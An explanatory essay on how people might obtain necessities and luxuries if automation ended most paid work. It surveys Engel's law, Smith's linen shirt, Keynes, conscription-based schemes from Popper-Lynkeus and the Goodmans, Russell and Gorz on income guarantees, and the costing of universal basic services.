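# Necessities and Luxuries under Automation: Who Gets What, and on What Terms

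## Necessities, luxuries and the part wages play

The distribution of necessities and luxuries under automation is a question in economics and political theory about how people would obtain the goods they need, and the goods they merely want, if machines came to do most of the work that now earns them a living. High automation means a hypothetical economy in which machines can do most of today's paid work. No such economy exists in 2026, and economists disagree about whether and when one will. The British economist John Maynard Keynes posed a version of the question in 1930, during a slump, and parts of the vocabulary go back further, to Adam Smith in the eighteenth century and the German statistician Ernst Engel in the nineteenth.

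The words "necessity" and "luxury" cause a good deal of trouble in this debate because each has one meaning in economics and another in politics. Economists call a good a necessity if people spend a falling share of their income on it as they grow richer, and a luxury if they spend a rising share. This test relies on spending records and involves no judgement about what anybody ought to have. In politics, a necessity is a good that nobody should have to go without, and a luxury is any other good. Somebody has to decide which goods count as necessities, and other people will dispute the decision.

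### Engel's law and income elasticity

Engel's law is that the poorer a family is, the larger the share of its budget it spends on food. Engel, who ran the statistical bureau of Saxony, based it in 1857 on the household budgets of 199 Belgian families. Families on relief spent about 71% of their budgets on food, poor but independent families 67%, and comfortable families 62%. The comfortable families still spent more money on food, roughly 760 francs a year against 460 for the families on relief.

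Engel's law was a bold claim to base on three groups of families from one country, but it has held up. Houthakker (1957) marked its centenary in *An International Comparison of Household Expenditure Patterns* by comparing about 40 surveys from about 30 countries, and all of them confirmed it. The strength of the effect was similar across the surveys, though not equal.

Economists measure that strength with the income elasticity of demand, which LibreTexts' *The income elasticity of demand*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives as a simple ratio:

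income elasticity = percentage change in the quantity bought ÷ percentage change in income

A necessity has an income elasticity between 0 and 1, and a luxury has one above 1. Suppose a household's income doubles from 2,000 to 4,000 a month while prices stay the same, so spending on each good rises as fast as the quantity bought. The household's spending on necessities will less than double, and its spending on luxuries will more than double.

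| | Before | After | Change | Elasticity | Share of income before | Share of income after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2,000 | 4,000 | +100% | | | |
| Food | 600 | 900 | +50% | 0.5 | 30% | 22.5% |
| Travel | 100 | 300 | +200% | 2 | 5% | 7.5% |

A good's income elasticity determines how its budget share changes as income grows. If income grows by a fraction g, the new share equals the old share times (1 + elasticity × g) ÷ (1 + g). Here g is 1, so food's share is multiplied by 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75, and travel's by 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5. An elasticity of exactly 1 leaves the share unchanged. For a change as large as a doubling, the elasticity depends on the base used for the percentages. With the midpoint between the old and new values as the base, the elasticity is 0.6 for food and 1.5 for travel, so food's is still below 1 and travel's still above it.

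Food and fuel typically have income elasticities below 1, according to LibreTexts, while leisure goods and foreign holidays have elasticities far above 1. Goods with negative elasticities, which people buy less of as they grow richer, are called inferior goods. The textbook's examples are public transit and laundromats.

The economic and political senses of "necessity" can classify the same good differently, as Engel's Belgian figures show. From families on relief to comfortable ones, the share of spending on education rose from 0.36% to 1.21%, the share on health, recreation and personal upkeep from 1.7% to 4.3%, and the share on clothing from just under 12% to 14%. By the economist's test, schooling, medical care and clothes all look like luxuries for Belgian workers in the 1850s, but few people today would leave them off a list of necessities. Where poor smokers spend a larger share of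 their income on tobacco than rich smokers do, it counts as an economic necessity, but hardly anyone proposes that a government should guarantee it. Spending data can help in drawing up a list of political necessities but is not enough on its own, since a rule of guaranteeing whatever has an elasticity below 1 could cover cigarettes and omit schools.

### Custom, superiority and position

One old way to decide what counts as a necessity is by custom. In *On the Revenue of the Sovereign or Commonwealth*, a book of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith distinguished necessaries from luxuries to work out the effects of taxes. He counted as necessaries the things that life itself requires, along with "whatever the custom of the country renders it indecent for creditable people" to lack, even those of the lowest rank. His example was a linen shirt. He supposed that the Greeks and Romans lived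 comfortably without linen, but in most of eighteenth-century Europe a respectable day-labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, because people would have taken its absence as a sign of disgraceful poverty. Leather shoes were a necessary for both sexes in England, only for men in Scotland, and for neither sex in France. Smith called everything else a luxury, including beer, and meant no reproach by the word.

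On this account, what counts as a necessity is a social fact that depends on place and time. An observer could in principle establish it by finding out what a respectable poor person would be ashamed to be without. The list of necessities can therefore lengthen as a country grows richer, which complicates a hopeful reading of Engel's law. In the worked example, the 600 that the household first spent on food would take only 15% of its doubled income. But the household now chooses to spend 900, and if its neighbours do the same, they may come to regard the better diet as the decent minimum. Whether a guarantee should track custom in this way, and who should decide, is a separate dispute.

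In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of their neighbours, and relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". He allowed that the desire for superiority may be insatiable, since it rises with the general level. But he argued that humanity might satisfy its absolute needs fairly soon, in the sense that people would prefer to give their further energies to non-economic purposes. He forecast that within a hundred years the standard of life in the progressive countries would be four to eight times higher, and that the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, would be solved or nearly so.

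Smith's shirt fits neither of Keynes's classes very well. The labourer needs it because other people have one, so the need is not absolute. But he wants it to avoid disgrace rather than to look superior, and a country can give everyone a linen shirt without making any shirt less useful for that purpose. Keynes's division therefore hides some needs that depend on comparison but that a rich society can meet for everybody.

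There are other goods that no society can supply to everybody. In the 1970s the economist Fred Hirsch developed the idea of the positional good, whose value depends on others not having it, such as the best address in a city. If a town of a hundred households has ten flats overlooking its only park, the flats go to the ten highest bidders. If every household's income then doubles, the bids rise and the same ten households get the flats. Many other luxuries, such as pianos, give their owners much the same pleasure however many other people have them, so machines that made them cheaply could in principle put them within everyone's reach.

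### How wages carry both kinds of good

Most people today buy both their necessities and their luxuries with wages, either their own or those of a parent or partner. Pensions, state benefits, rents and dividends matter too, but pensions usually depend on past earnings, and governments raise much of the money for benefits by taxing current earnings. Wages played a similar part in the eighteenth century. Smith observed that the lower ranks of society consumed more in total value than everyone above them, because almost the whole capital of a country went to working people each year as wages.

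Smith also linked wages to necessities in his analysis of taxes. He argued that labourers must be able to buy necessities, so a tax that makes bread or candles more expensive will push up wages, and employers or their customers will end up paying it. A tax on luxuries does not raise wages. When Britain put an extra three shillings on a barrel of strong beer, common labourers in London still earned eighteen to twenty pence a day.

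The argument works only while employers need the labourer, and high automation would remove that condition for most jobs. Where a machine can do the same work equally well, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs. People might then lose their jobs, or keep them at wages that no longer cover necessities such as food and a decent shirt. If the income of the household in the example fell from 4,000 a month back to 2,000 and its spending returned to the earlier pattern, it would cut travel by two-thirds and food by one-third. Households cut luxuries first, but a large enough fall in income makes them cut necessities too. All this could happen while total output rose, so the problem would be people's claims on the output rather than a shortage of goods.

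Keynes used the term "technological unemployment" for what happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* treats it as a temporary maladjustment and proposes sharing out the remaining work in the longer run, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. The fifteen-hour week has not come. *Labor's Paradise Lost*, a 2012 Project Syndicate commentary, noted that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and blamed the well-off for taking most of the productivity gains since then. Other explanations are possible, and people may also have preferred more goods to more leisure. If the commentary is even partly right, growth in output alone does not bring either the leisure or the income to the people Keynes had in mind.

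The evidence that AI has begun to break the wage channel is mixed. American unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026 (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*), but the labour force also shrank by a million people over the year, which makes the rate look better (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The most worrying sign comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software firm, to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. It found that 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations were falling behind while experienced workers were not.

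Their August 2026 revision put the gap at 19% by June 2026, up from 15% in July 2025, according to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The 19% measures how far young people in exposed jobs have fallen behind peers in less exposed ones, not the share who have lost work to AI. The revision found no economy-wide displacement. The gap narrows once the researchers account for education, and part of it opened before generative AI was in wide use.

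Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same damage in a national household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026 relative to earlier summers or to older graduates, and the result did not change when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

Capable machines have so far done little visible harm to employment. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, explains that a job is a bundle of tasks, and automating one of them need not remove the job. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. AI now routinely helps to read scans, and radiologists are in short supply. This explanation fits the past decade well, but it is less reassuring about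 high automation, which by definition means machines that can do most of the tasks in a job. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned of unemployment at 10–20% within five years. Similar forecasts have failed before, which is a reason to treat high automation as a hypothesis, though one worth planning for.

### The rival answers

If wages did stop providing for most people, something else would have to. Proposals differ over how much to guarantee and whether to provide it as goods, services, money or property. A work-for-luxuries arrangement would guarantee necessities to everyone and leave people to buy luxuries with their earnings. Universal basic services (UBS) would meet basic needs through public services that are free or nearly free to everyone who needs them. A universal basic income (UBI) would pay everyone a regular sum in cash, with no means test or work requirement.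 A universal high income would pay everyone enough for far more than necessities. Universal basic capital would give everyone income-earning assets, so that they received a share of the income from machines as owners. Some economists would set up no general guarantee and rely on wages, falling prices and limited assistance for those who still fell short.

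## Guaranteed necessities with luxuries earned by work

A system that guarantees necessities and lets people earn luxuries through work could run short of necessities, because people who already have food and a home can turn down the jobs that produce them. The Austrian engineer Josef Popper-Lynkeus (1838–1921) proposed to solve this by conscription. Everyone fit to work would owe the state some years of labour making necessities, and could earn luxuries in the rest of their time.

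### Conscripts for necessities, a market for luxuries

Popper-Lynkeus sketched his plan in 1878 and published it in full in 1912. He called the duty he proposed *Nährpflicht* ("duty to nourish"), a word he coined to rhyme with *Wehrpflicht*, military conscription, which he wanted to abolish. He reasoned that if a state may draft people to protect its citizens from foreign enemies, it may also draft them to protect everyone from destitution. His social writings remain untranslated, but *Universal basic income in Viennese Late Enlightenment* (Linsbichler and Vianna Franco, 2025) reconstructs the plan from the German texts.

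The state would first nationalise the industries that make and distribute necessities, such as food, water, energy and transport, and compensate the owners out of taxes. Later it would phase out money in those industries, so that people received the goods directly. A ministry would work out what everyone needed in physical units, such as kilograms of food, cubic metres of gas and pieces of clothing. For food, it would start from the needs of an adult working man and scale them for women, children and the old. The ministry would add up these needs to get total demand, then calculate the labour, materials and imports required to meet it.

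The list covered food, housing, heating and light, clothing, health care, public services and transport. The diet consisted of meat, bread, potatoes, butter, cheese, milk and sugar, with fruit left for a later round of planning. Popper-Lynkeus considered these needs objective, to be determined by physiology and hygiene, but he was willing to add coffee if enough people asked for it.

Everything off the list was a luxury, which people would buy with money in an ordinary market. Popper-Lynkeus did not object to profit, rent or interest in that market. He saw no reason why abolishing them would feed anybody, and he thought entrepreneurs were good for technology and the arts. He also briefly suggested a cash payment to everyone for a few "cultural" goods, so people would not have had to earn every luxury. In his 1916 autobiography he called this payment a key part of the programme.

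He calculated the workforce needed for Germany, which he expected to have 70 million people by 1916 or 1917. The service would need 7.2 million men, each serving for 13 years, and 4.6 million women, each serving for 8, at about seven hours a day. That is 11.8 million people serving at once, or about 17% of the population. Dividing the totals by the years of service gives a yearly intake of about 550,000 men and 575,000 women, probably close to everyone who reached adulthood each year. He relied on second-hand statistics and national averages, and did not claim that his figures were exact.

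Popper-Lynkeus wrote very little about people who refused to serve. He believed hardly anyone would refuse once they understood the plan. His only comment on the American novelist Edward Bellamy's idea of jailing refusers on bread and water was that it was "probably unnecessary" and left an uncomfortable impression. The second edition, published in 1923 after his death, says that in the most extreme cases, if all persuasion failed, the state should withhold the goods. Philippe Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght, two leading advocates of UBI, conclude that he made the guarantee conditional on work. Linsbichler and Vianna Franco disagree because his earlier books repeatedly promise the minimum to everyone under any circumstances, though they admit the evidence is thin either way. The 1912 book also proposed that the state limit the population by killing some newborn children of mothers who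 already had many.

In a December 1918 letter, *To the Society "A Guaranteed Subsistence for All"*, Albert Einstein called a secure minimum for every citizen the most important social goal, but he rejected a "nourishment army" as the means because he was convinced it would be highly uneconomical. He wanted public soup kitchens where anyone disabled or unemployed had a right to the essentials. He expected the wish for a better life, together with people's disdain for those who do not work, to keep the economy going. He thought dire need paralysed people more than it drove them to work.

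Einstein gave no figures, but the worry is reasonable. A conscript earns nothing extra by working well, and without prices the ministry's planners would find it hard to tell when they were wasting labour. His alternative would also guarantee much less, since the soup kitchens would serve only people who could not support themselves.

### Necessities for all, without conscription

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a similar arrangement in the same year, but without conscription. In *Work and Pay*, a chapter of *Roads to Freedom* (1918), he started from the proposals of the anarchists of his day, who wanted common goods to be free and nobody to be obliged or paid to work. Russell thought these were separate proposals and that only the free goods were likely to work.

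Russell's reasoning about free goods starts with bread. The rich spend so little of their income on bread that its price hardly restrains them, yet they eat only a limited amount. Water was already free to use without limit, and few people left the taps running. Russell concluded that a society could give away any good if people would take less of it for nothing than the society could easily produce. It could add goods to the free list one at a time and remove them if this went wrong. The test favours goods like bread, which people soon have enough of.

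Russell was much less sure that people would keep working without any reward, but he also disliked the orthodox socialist answer of making subsistence depend on work. Officials would then decide what counted as work, and he did not expect them to include writing books against the government or painting in a style the Royal Academy disliked.

His compromise was to guarantee everyone "a certain small income, sufficient for necessaries", whether they worked or not. People willing to do work that the community recognised as useful would get a larger income, as large as total output allowed. People who chose to work half the usual hours could get something in between, and those in especially disagreeable trades could get more than most. He argued that people would keep working because those with private incomes just large enough to keep them from want almost always looked for paid work to afford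 luxuries. That was a casual remark about a small class of people in 1918, and modern experiments with cash payments are better evidence.

Russell's own plan still gives a role to the officials he distrusted, because someone has to recognise work as useful. The stakes are lower, though, since a painter they rejected would lose luxuries but still have food.

Russell would pay the larger income to everyone willing to work, including those who were idle through no fault of their own, so people who lost their jobs to machines would still receive it. This provision matters more under high automation than it did in 1918. But willingness is hard to test when there are no jobs to offer, so the larger income might go to nearly everybody.

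### Two currencies and a short list

*Communitas* (Goodman and Goodman, 1947; revised 1960), a book on town planning by the writer Paul Goodman and his architect brother Percival, revived the idea of conscription. The Goodmans' main reason was to keep the government out of the rest of the economy.

The Goodmans argued that a modern welfare state protects people's subsistence in a roundabout way. It pays benefits out of taxes on the whole economy, so it has to keep the whole economy running at full capacity, including the parts that make things nobody needs. That leads to planning, subsidies and make-work. Officials press the unemployed to take jobs they do not want, and the government then has to regulate those jobs because people cannot refuse them. The Goodmans estimated that less than a tenth of the American economy was concerned with subsistence goods. They thought it would be simpler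 for the state to produce those goods itself and leave the rest of the economy alone.

The state would provide five things:

- food, sufficient for health and palatable, but without variety
- uniform clothing for all seasons
- shelter
- medical service
- transportation

The Goodmans left out primary education because they regarded it as a public good that ordinary taxes should pay for. They also expected medicine and transport to need some arrangement with the private economy, since nobody would build a second set of railways.

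The arrangement needs two currencies. People would get the five provisions with certificates, which they could not sell or exchange, much like wartime ration stamps. They would use ordinary money for everything else. The ban on selling or exchanging certificates would prevent people from gambling away their subsistence, selling it to a creditor, or growing rich by buying up other people's.

Everyone would owe a period of labour service. The Goodmans suggested that people serve the first stretch in person, from 18 to 20 or so, and later be allowed to pay substitutes at the going wage. In 1945 they guessed that subsistence for all Americans would take at most one-seventh of the available labour time. In 1959 they guessed one-tenth, which they translated into six or seven years of a man's life. But a tenth of a 45-year working life is four and a half years, and a seventh is about six and a half,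 so they may have updated the fraction and not the years. They acknowledged that these were guesses, since many people would not bother to collect the plain food or live in the plain housing, and nobody knew how cheap such goods would be if factories made only a few standard types.

Goodman and Goodman held that the state must add nothing beyond the minimum, even something very cheap, because they cared more about keeping the government's reach small than about making people better off. They thought that a person who no longer had to keep up with a competitive society might do without a radio, which the economist Stuart Chase had counted as indispensable for every home.

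Adam Smith counted as necessities the things that custom makes it shameful to lack, such as a linen shirt in his day. The list looks too short by that test, since a state-issue suit might mark its wearer as poor more surely than a missing linen shirt did. The Goodmans replied that people spend much of their money for a decent appearance only because everyone else does. They may be right, but their plan keeps a competitive economy alongside the guaranteed one, so the pressure to match other people's spending could remain.

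The Goodmans were just as strict about housing. The state would supply trailers and mass-produced houses that lasted ten to twenty years. It could site them fairly easily in the country or on the edge of a town of a hundred thousand people, but not in a city of more than a million. The Goodmans' breakdown of rent in such a city gave several reasons. Crowding requires extra paving, water, sewage and policing, scarce land becomes a business in itself, and builders cannot mass-produce houses for odd urban plots. They concluded that living in a great city is a luxury, even in a slum, and that people who wanted it should work for the extra money. Their position is consistent, but it would house people who live on the guarantee far from many of the jobs that might earn them luxuries. The Goodmans expected big-city employers to run short of ordinary labour and to have to work to attract it.

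They admitted that the plan was coercive, but thought it less so than the life most wage earners already led, because the service had an end and a job taken out of need did not. They worried more about boredom. Millions of Americans, relieved of the need to earn, might have no idea what to do, and some would follow the first demagogue who offered them something exciting.

### Whether a right to an income needs a duty to work

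The French philosopher André Gorz also wanted everyone to work, but out of concern for the standing of those who receive the income. In Gorz (1989), *The Right to an Income and the Right to Work*, part of his *Critique of Economic Reason*, he proposed cutting the normal working year from 1,600 hours to 1,000 over fifteen to twenty years while everyone kept a full income. Work that had employed ten people would then employ sixteen. People would receive their income in two cheques, one a wage for the work they did and the other from a social fund. They could work two days a week, or every other month, or take two years off and make up the hours later. Each person would have to work about 20,000 to 30,000 hours over a lifetime.

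By comparison, 13 years in Popper-Lynkeus's service, at seven hours a day and 300 days a year, comes to about 27,000 hours, which would have earned only necessities. Gorz's hours would earn a whole normal standard of living. Gorz did not draw a firm line between necessities and luxuries. He mentioned the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson's scheme, in which a socialised sector would supply all necessities and a free sector would supply optional goods, but left open whether it was a good idea.

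Under Gorz's scheme, a person who refused to work and fell far behind on hours would get a warning letter or two and then lose the second cheque, much as a bank stops an overdraft. He did not think this oppressive, since the rule was the same for everybody.

Gorz defended the duty to contribute by considering someone who receives money and owes nothing in return. If society asks nothing of me, he wrote, it does not need me, and it can take away tomorrow what it grants today. Contributing gives a person a claim to support that does not depend on other people's goodwill. He also pointed to the English poor relief of 1795, which guaranteed the rural poor a minimum income tied to the price of bread. Landowners could dismiss their permanent labourers and hire them by the day at harvest, because the parish would feed them for the rest of the year.

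This is a serious worry about any guarantee under high automation. Gorz's remedy works less well there, because a duty to work gives people a hold over society only if society needs their work. He rejected "unreal" jobs that governments invent to justify an allowance. If machines did nearly all the necessary work, a few compulsory hours of work would be hard to distinguish from these jobs.

Gorz later changed his mind and by the mid-1990s favoured a subsistence income, according to Fourel and Gollain's *André Gorz* (2014). In *Reclaiming Work* (1997), as the blog Idealoblog (2017) quotes him, he wrote that the income must allow people to refuse work and "inhuman" conditions. In *Quel type de travail prend fin ?*, an interview from the same year, he treated work as the source of social rights in the age of mass production, which he thought was passing. He had earlier feared that a basic income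 would give employers an excuse to offer badly paid casual jobs, but he now argued that a large enough income would have the opposite effect, because people could turn those jobs down.

Some socialists in the 2020s have instead revived the older idea of sharing necessary labour. They point out that money is worth only what it can buy. If a country of 100 million people pays everyone a basic income but produces enough food and housing for only 80 million, prices will rise until the income no longer covers necessities, and some people will have to work after all. So the scheme depends on enough people producing necessities, even though no one has to work to receive the income.

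Societies get people to do such jobs by force, by a shared belief that one ought to work, or by pay. Left-wing supporters of a "post-work" society want to end the economic pressure to work and discredit the work ethic. That would leave only pay, and these socialists expect the necessary wages to be very high. They would rather have everyone do a fair share under a democratic plan, so that nobody has to do much. They add that people need laboratories, instruments and workshops to do anything interesting with their free time, and that someone has to make those too.

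The point about production is right and applies to every guarantee, but the point about pay is weaker. Russell's arrangement relies on pay, and if wages were good, the wish for luxuries might well be enough to fill the necessary jobs. The argument also assumes that necessary work will still need a lot of human labour. These socialists expect teaching, care and maintenance to resist automation, which is possible, but high automation by definition means that most such work is automated.

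### The case for dividing the economy

Few writers in 2025 and 2026 argue for combining guaranteed necessities for all with a market for luxuries. Linsbichler and Vianna Franco write as historians and do not recommend the plan they describe. They note that governments have largely abandoned conscription as a way of producing goods and pay for public services with taxes. This may be part of the reason the combination has few advocates, because it is hard to persuade people to accept compulsory labour when they could pay a tax instead.

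The arrangement still has attractions. People receive food and housing directly, so a rise in the price of bread or rent cannot erode the guarantee, as it can with a fixed payment. Because the guarantee covers everyone, officials need not investigate who is poor enough to qualify. And if wages largely disappeared, a government that relied on taxing them would lose revenue just when more people needed help, whereas Popper-Lynkeus's state would already own the farms and factories that made the necessities.

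Automation would also weaken the main objection to conscription. If machines did nine-tenths of the work in Popper-Lynkeus's service, the required term would fall from 13 years to about 16 months for men and from 8 years to under 10 months for women. Nobody would have to serve if machines did all of the work.

Whether the state would stay small depends on which necessities it guarantees. Popper-Lynkeus's ministry would have run the food, energy, housing and transport of a great power and commanded 17% of its people. The Goodmans' state is smaller because their list of necessities is so bare, and it stays small only if voters never add to that list. Under high automation additions would cost little, so keeping the list short would be hardest to defend when it denied people the most.

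The case for the free market is stronger when necessities are guaranteed, because workers can leave bad employers and people with ideas can risk their savings on them. The Goodmans expected a revival of small businesses for this reason. They also thought the government could relax its protection of unions, and of women and children at work. That seems rash, since an employer can still mistreat a child whose food is guaranteed.

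This arrangement assumes that people can find some way to earn. Under high automation many might not, and they would have to live on the guaranteed necessities alone, which in the Goodmans' version means plain food, a uniform and a trailer outside town. The fewer necessities are guaranteed, the more the arrangement depends on there being paid work for anyone who wants it.

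## Free public services for basic needs

Universal basic services (UBS) would supply necessities directly to everyone, as Popper-Lynkeus wanted, but paid staff would do the work and taxes would fund it. Britain already provides schools and the National Health Service this way. Supporters of UBS want to do the same for things people now buy, such as bus journeys and internet access.

The name "universal basic services" comes from *Social prosperity for the future* (Portes, Reed and Percy, 2017), a report by the Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London. The report listed seven services that people need to be safe, to use their own abilities, or to take part in society. Health care, education, and the legal and democratic system were already free in Britain. The report proposed adding shelter, food, transport and information (a phone, broadband and the BBC).

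### Needs that can be met in full

People can spend money on anything, but a bus pass only covers bus travel, so supporters of universal basic services (UBS) have to explain why the state should decide what people receive. The fullest explanation is Ian Gough's *The Case for Universal Basic Services* (2020), which draws on a theory he published with Len Doyal in 1991. They argued that all people have three basic needs, health, autonomy and participation in society, and that anyone who goes without them suffers serious harm, whatever that person wants. Meeting these needs in turn requires things such as water, food, shelter, education, health care, close relationships and economic security.

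Gough claims that needs differ from wants in two ways. First, meeting one need does not make up for leaving another unmet. Extra schooling, for example, does not relieve a child's hunger. Second, needs can be fully met. More food greatly improves the health of someone who has too little, but further increases help less and eventually stop helping. A government can therefore aim to bring everyone up to a decent threshold and stop there.

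The needs are universal, but the goods that satisfy them vary with time and place. Adam Smith's linen shirt, which fits neither of Keynes's two classes, was necessary for taking part in society at the time. Gough's list for modern Britain includes a phone, a computer and an internet connection as things people need to take part today. But the cost of meeting the same needs can keep rising. Health care is the hardest case for the theory because medicine keeps producing new treatments for people it once could not have helped.

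Gough wants ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to deliberate on which goods satisfy a need at a given time, rather than leaving the decision to officials or academics alone. The Irish citizens' assembly of 2016–2018 worked this way before the referendum that legalised abortion. Markets would still supply goods that people want but do not need.

### Who provides the services, and what "free" means

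Anna Coote, of the New Economics Foundation, and Andrew Percy, who co-wrote the 2017 report, developed the idea in *The Case for Universal Basic Services* (2020), a book with the same title as Gough's article. By "basic" they mean sufficient rather than minimal, as the Citizen's Basic Income Trust notes in its review article on the book. The Goodmans, by contrast, wanted the guarantee to be bare.

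The state would guarantee the services without necessarily running them. Under Coote and Percy's rules, as Gough summarises them, public bodies, companies and voluntary groups could all provide services if they accepted enforceable duties to the public. Decisions would be made at the most local level that could handle them, and users would help to plan the services. The state would write the entitlements into law, raise the money and set standards.

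Not everything would be free. Coote and Percy require services to be accessible and affordable according to need, and what that means depends on the service:

- **Housing.** The 2017 plan would build 1.5 million social homes and charge no rent or council tax for them, with an allowance for energy and water.
- **Food.** The same plan would give seven free meals a week to people in households that worry about running out.
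- **Transport.** Everyone would get the free bus pass that older people already have.
- **Care.** Gough points to Scotland, where people over 65 get free personal care if the local authority finds that they need it.
- **Internet access.** Every household would get basic broadband and every adult a basic phone package.

Later versions of UBS rely more on subsidy and regulation. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The case for a Social Guarantee* proposes a mixture of services, subsidies and rules to make essentials affordable, including housing, energy, child care and internet access. People would mostly still buy their own food, so UBS does least about food, which Engel's law made the standard example of a necessity.

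### The 2017 costing

Portes and colleagues estimated that the four new services would increase spending in the UK by a total of 2.3% of GDP. This figure seems to include £3.0bn for 650 new local assemblies to design and oversee the services. Each service's share in the table is calculated from that figure, and the shares do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Service | What people would get | Cost per year | Share of GDP | Weekly value to a household that uses it |
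|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 1.5 million rent-free homes, help with bills | £13.0bn | 0.7% | £86.87 |
| Food | 1.8 billion meals | £4.0bn | 0.2% | £12.96 |
| Transport | Free local buses | £5.2bn | 0.3% | £21.20 |
| Information | Phone, broadband, TV licence | £19.9bn | 1.0% | £5.43 |
| Four services | | £42.2bn | 2.1% | £126.46 |
| Local assemblies | | £3.0bn | 0.2% | |

These sums are small because two of the services are far from universal. The new homes would meet only 30% of housing needs in the poorest tenth of households and 25% in the next tenth. The meals would go to the 8% of households that had worried about food in the previous year. The paper states both limits and also prices a food service open to everyone at £21.2bn, which would raise the cost of the four services to about £59bn, or 3% of GDP.

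The housing figure also depends on a low interest rate. Building the homes would cost £283.5bn, which the government would repay over 30 years at 1.8% interest. The repayments would be £12.3bn a year, compared with about £18.4bn at 5% interest.

Some of the newer estimates are higher. Gough estimates that free bus travel would cost 0.26% of GDP, plus another 0.63% for investment, because free passes don't help people who have no bus service. He also reports that extending Scotland's free care to England would cost about £4bn a year, and that a comprehensive care system would cost about £6bn. His article gives these as 2% and 3% of GDP, but the correct shares are about 0.2% and 0.3%.

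For comparison, Portes and colleagues calculated that paying every citizen £73.10 a week, the unemployment benefit of the time, would cost just under £250bn, or 13% of GDP. Universal basic services would cost much less but provide much less, since a bus pass, a phone and seven meals a week are not enough to live on.

### The social wage

Free services save people money they would otherwise have to spend, and advocates call this saving the "social wage". It is worth a larger share of income to the poor than to the rich, even when both use the same services.

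Suppose two households of the same size have incomes of £15,000 and £85,000 a year. Each uses free services that cost £6,000 a year to provide, and a flat income tax pays for them. The services cost £12,000 in total and the incomes add up to £100,000, so the tax rate is 12%.

| | Poorer household | Richer household |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £15,000 | £85,000 |
| Value of services | £6,000 (40% of income) | £6,000 (7% of income) |
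| Tax at 12% | £1,800 | £10,200 |
| Net effect | +£4,200 (+28%) | −£4,200 (−5%) |

The poorer household pays 15% of the tax, so it gains without any means test as long as it uses more than 15% of the services.

Public services are worth more to poor people than to rich people, relative to their incomes. Gough cites data from 27 rich countries in the late 2000s, where existing public services were worth 76% of disposable income to the poorest fifth of people and 14% to the richest fifth. Health care and education made up most of this. According to the ONS, Britain's statistics office, the poorest fifth had an average of £15,200 in 2023–24 after cash benefits and direct taxes. Adding public services and subtracting taxes on spending raised that to £25,700. For the richest fifth, the same adjustments lowered the average slightly, from £85,600 to £85,100.

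These figures have limits. Statisticians usually value a free service at what it costs to provide, so a badly run hospital counts for as much as a good one with the same budget. Gough himself also says that meeting one need does not make up for leaving another unmet. A family with £10,000 worth of schooling and medical treatment may still be unable to pay the rent.

The 2017 report also claimed, on weak evidence, that its services would always deliver more value than the same money handed out as cash. It compared the £126.46 a week that a household using every service would gain with the £12.47 that each person would get if the government shared the budget out equally. But about four-fifths of the £126.46 comes from housing and food, which only poor households would receive, so the comparison is largely between targeted services and untargeted cash. Free information services, the most expensive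 part of the plan, would be worth £5.43 a week to a household in the poorest tenth, less than the £5.88 that the same budget would pay to every person.

### Why supply these things collectively

Supporters' first argument is efficiency. One network of pipes, cables or railways is cheaper to build than two, so private owners face little competition and can overcharge. Customers also spend time comparing pensions and energy suppliers, and governments spend money writing contracts and monitoring the firms that win them. Gough thinks public provision can avoid much of this. The argument is stronger for housing. If everyone in a city with too few homes receives more cash, some of it will go to landlords as higher rent, whereas a new social home adds to the supply.

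The argument from equal access is simpler. Holt (2022), in *The Justice of Decommodification*, points out that people who cannot pay a fare can still ride a free bus. Holt draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who wrote that "the market is not suited to answer claims of need". Free services also stay available to people as their earnings rise, unlike means-tested benefits.

Supporters also expect free services to use fewer resources. Gough cites health care, whose carbon footprint per person in the United States is more than twice that in Britain and three and a half times that in several other European countries. But the United States also spends far more on medicine, so public provision may explain only part of the gap. Buses are a better example, because forty people on one bus need less fuel than forty people in cars. The saving depends on passengers leaving their cars at home, though,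 and some of the extra bus journeys would replace walking.

### Uniformity, queues and the loss of choice

Giving everyone the same entitlement may not meet anyone's particular needs well. Gough himself raises this problem with care, since a patient with Alzheimer's disease needs quite different help from someone who has recently lost the ability to walk. He proposes making the right to care universal while national and local rules allow for different kinds of help. Portes and colleagues similarly imagined local food services that would run canteens in some places and provide boxes of ingredients in others.

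Free public services work fairly well for care, since professionals already assess each patient. They work less well for goods where people's tastes differ. Kenney Jacob's *Universal Basic Services*, an undated online essay that broadly favours the idea, gives the example of a family that would rather live near relatives than in the public housing on offer. Jacob also warns that a guarantee of food can resemble a ration queue.

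Free services in general risk queues, because no price limits demand. Local buses might pass Bertrand Russell's test for free goods in most places, since few people want to ride them all day. Free homes in London would fail it, so the 2017 plan would have officials allocate homes by need.

Governments can also let a service decline without abolishing anyone's right to it, as Britain has done on a large scale. According to the Resolution Foundation's *At your service?* (2025), spending on "unprotected" services such as courts, police and social care has fallen from 8.3% of GDP to 5.9% since 2007–08, which helped to pay for more health care. Supporters of universal basic services see such cuts as a reason to strengthen services. They want legal entitlements and argue that preventing illness and hardship costs less than dealing with them later. A legal right would help, but it cannot by itself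 fix a shortage of nurses. High automation might shorten queues caused by staff shortages, but it would do much less about a shortage of land where people want to live.

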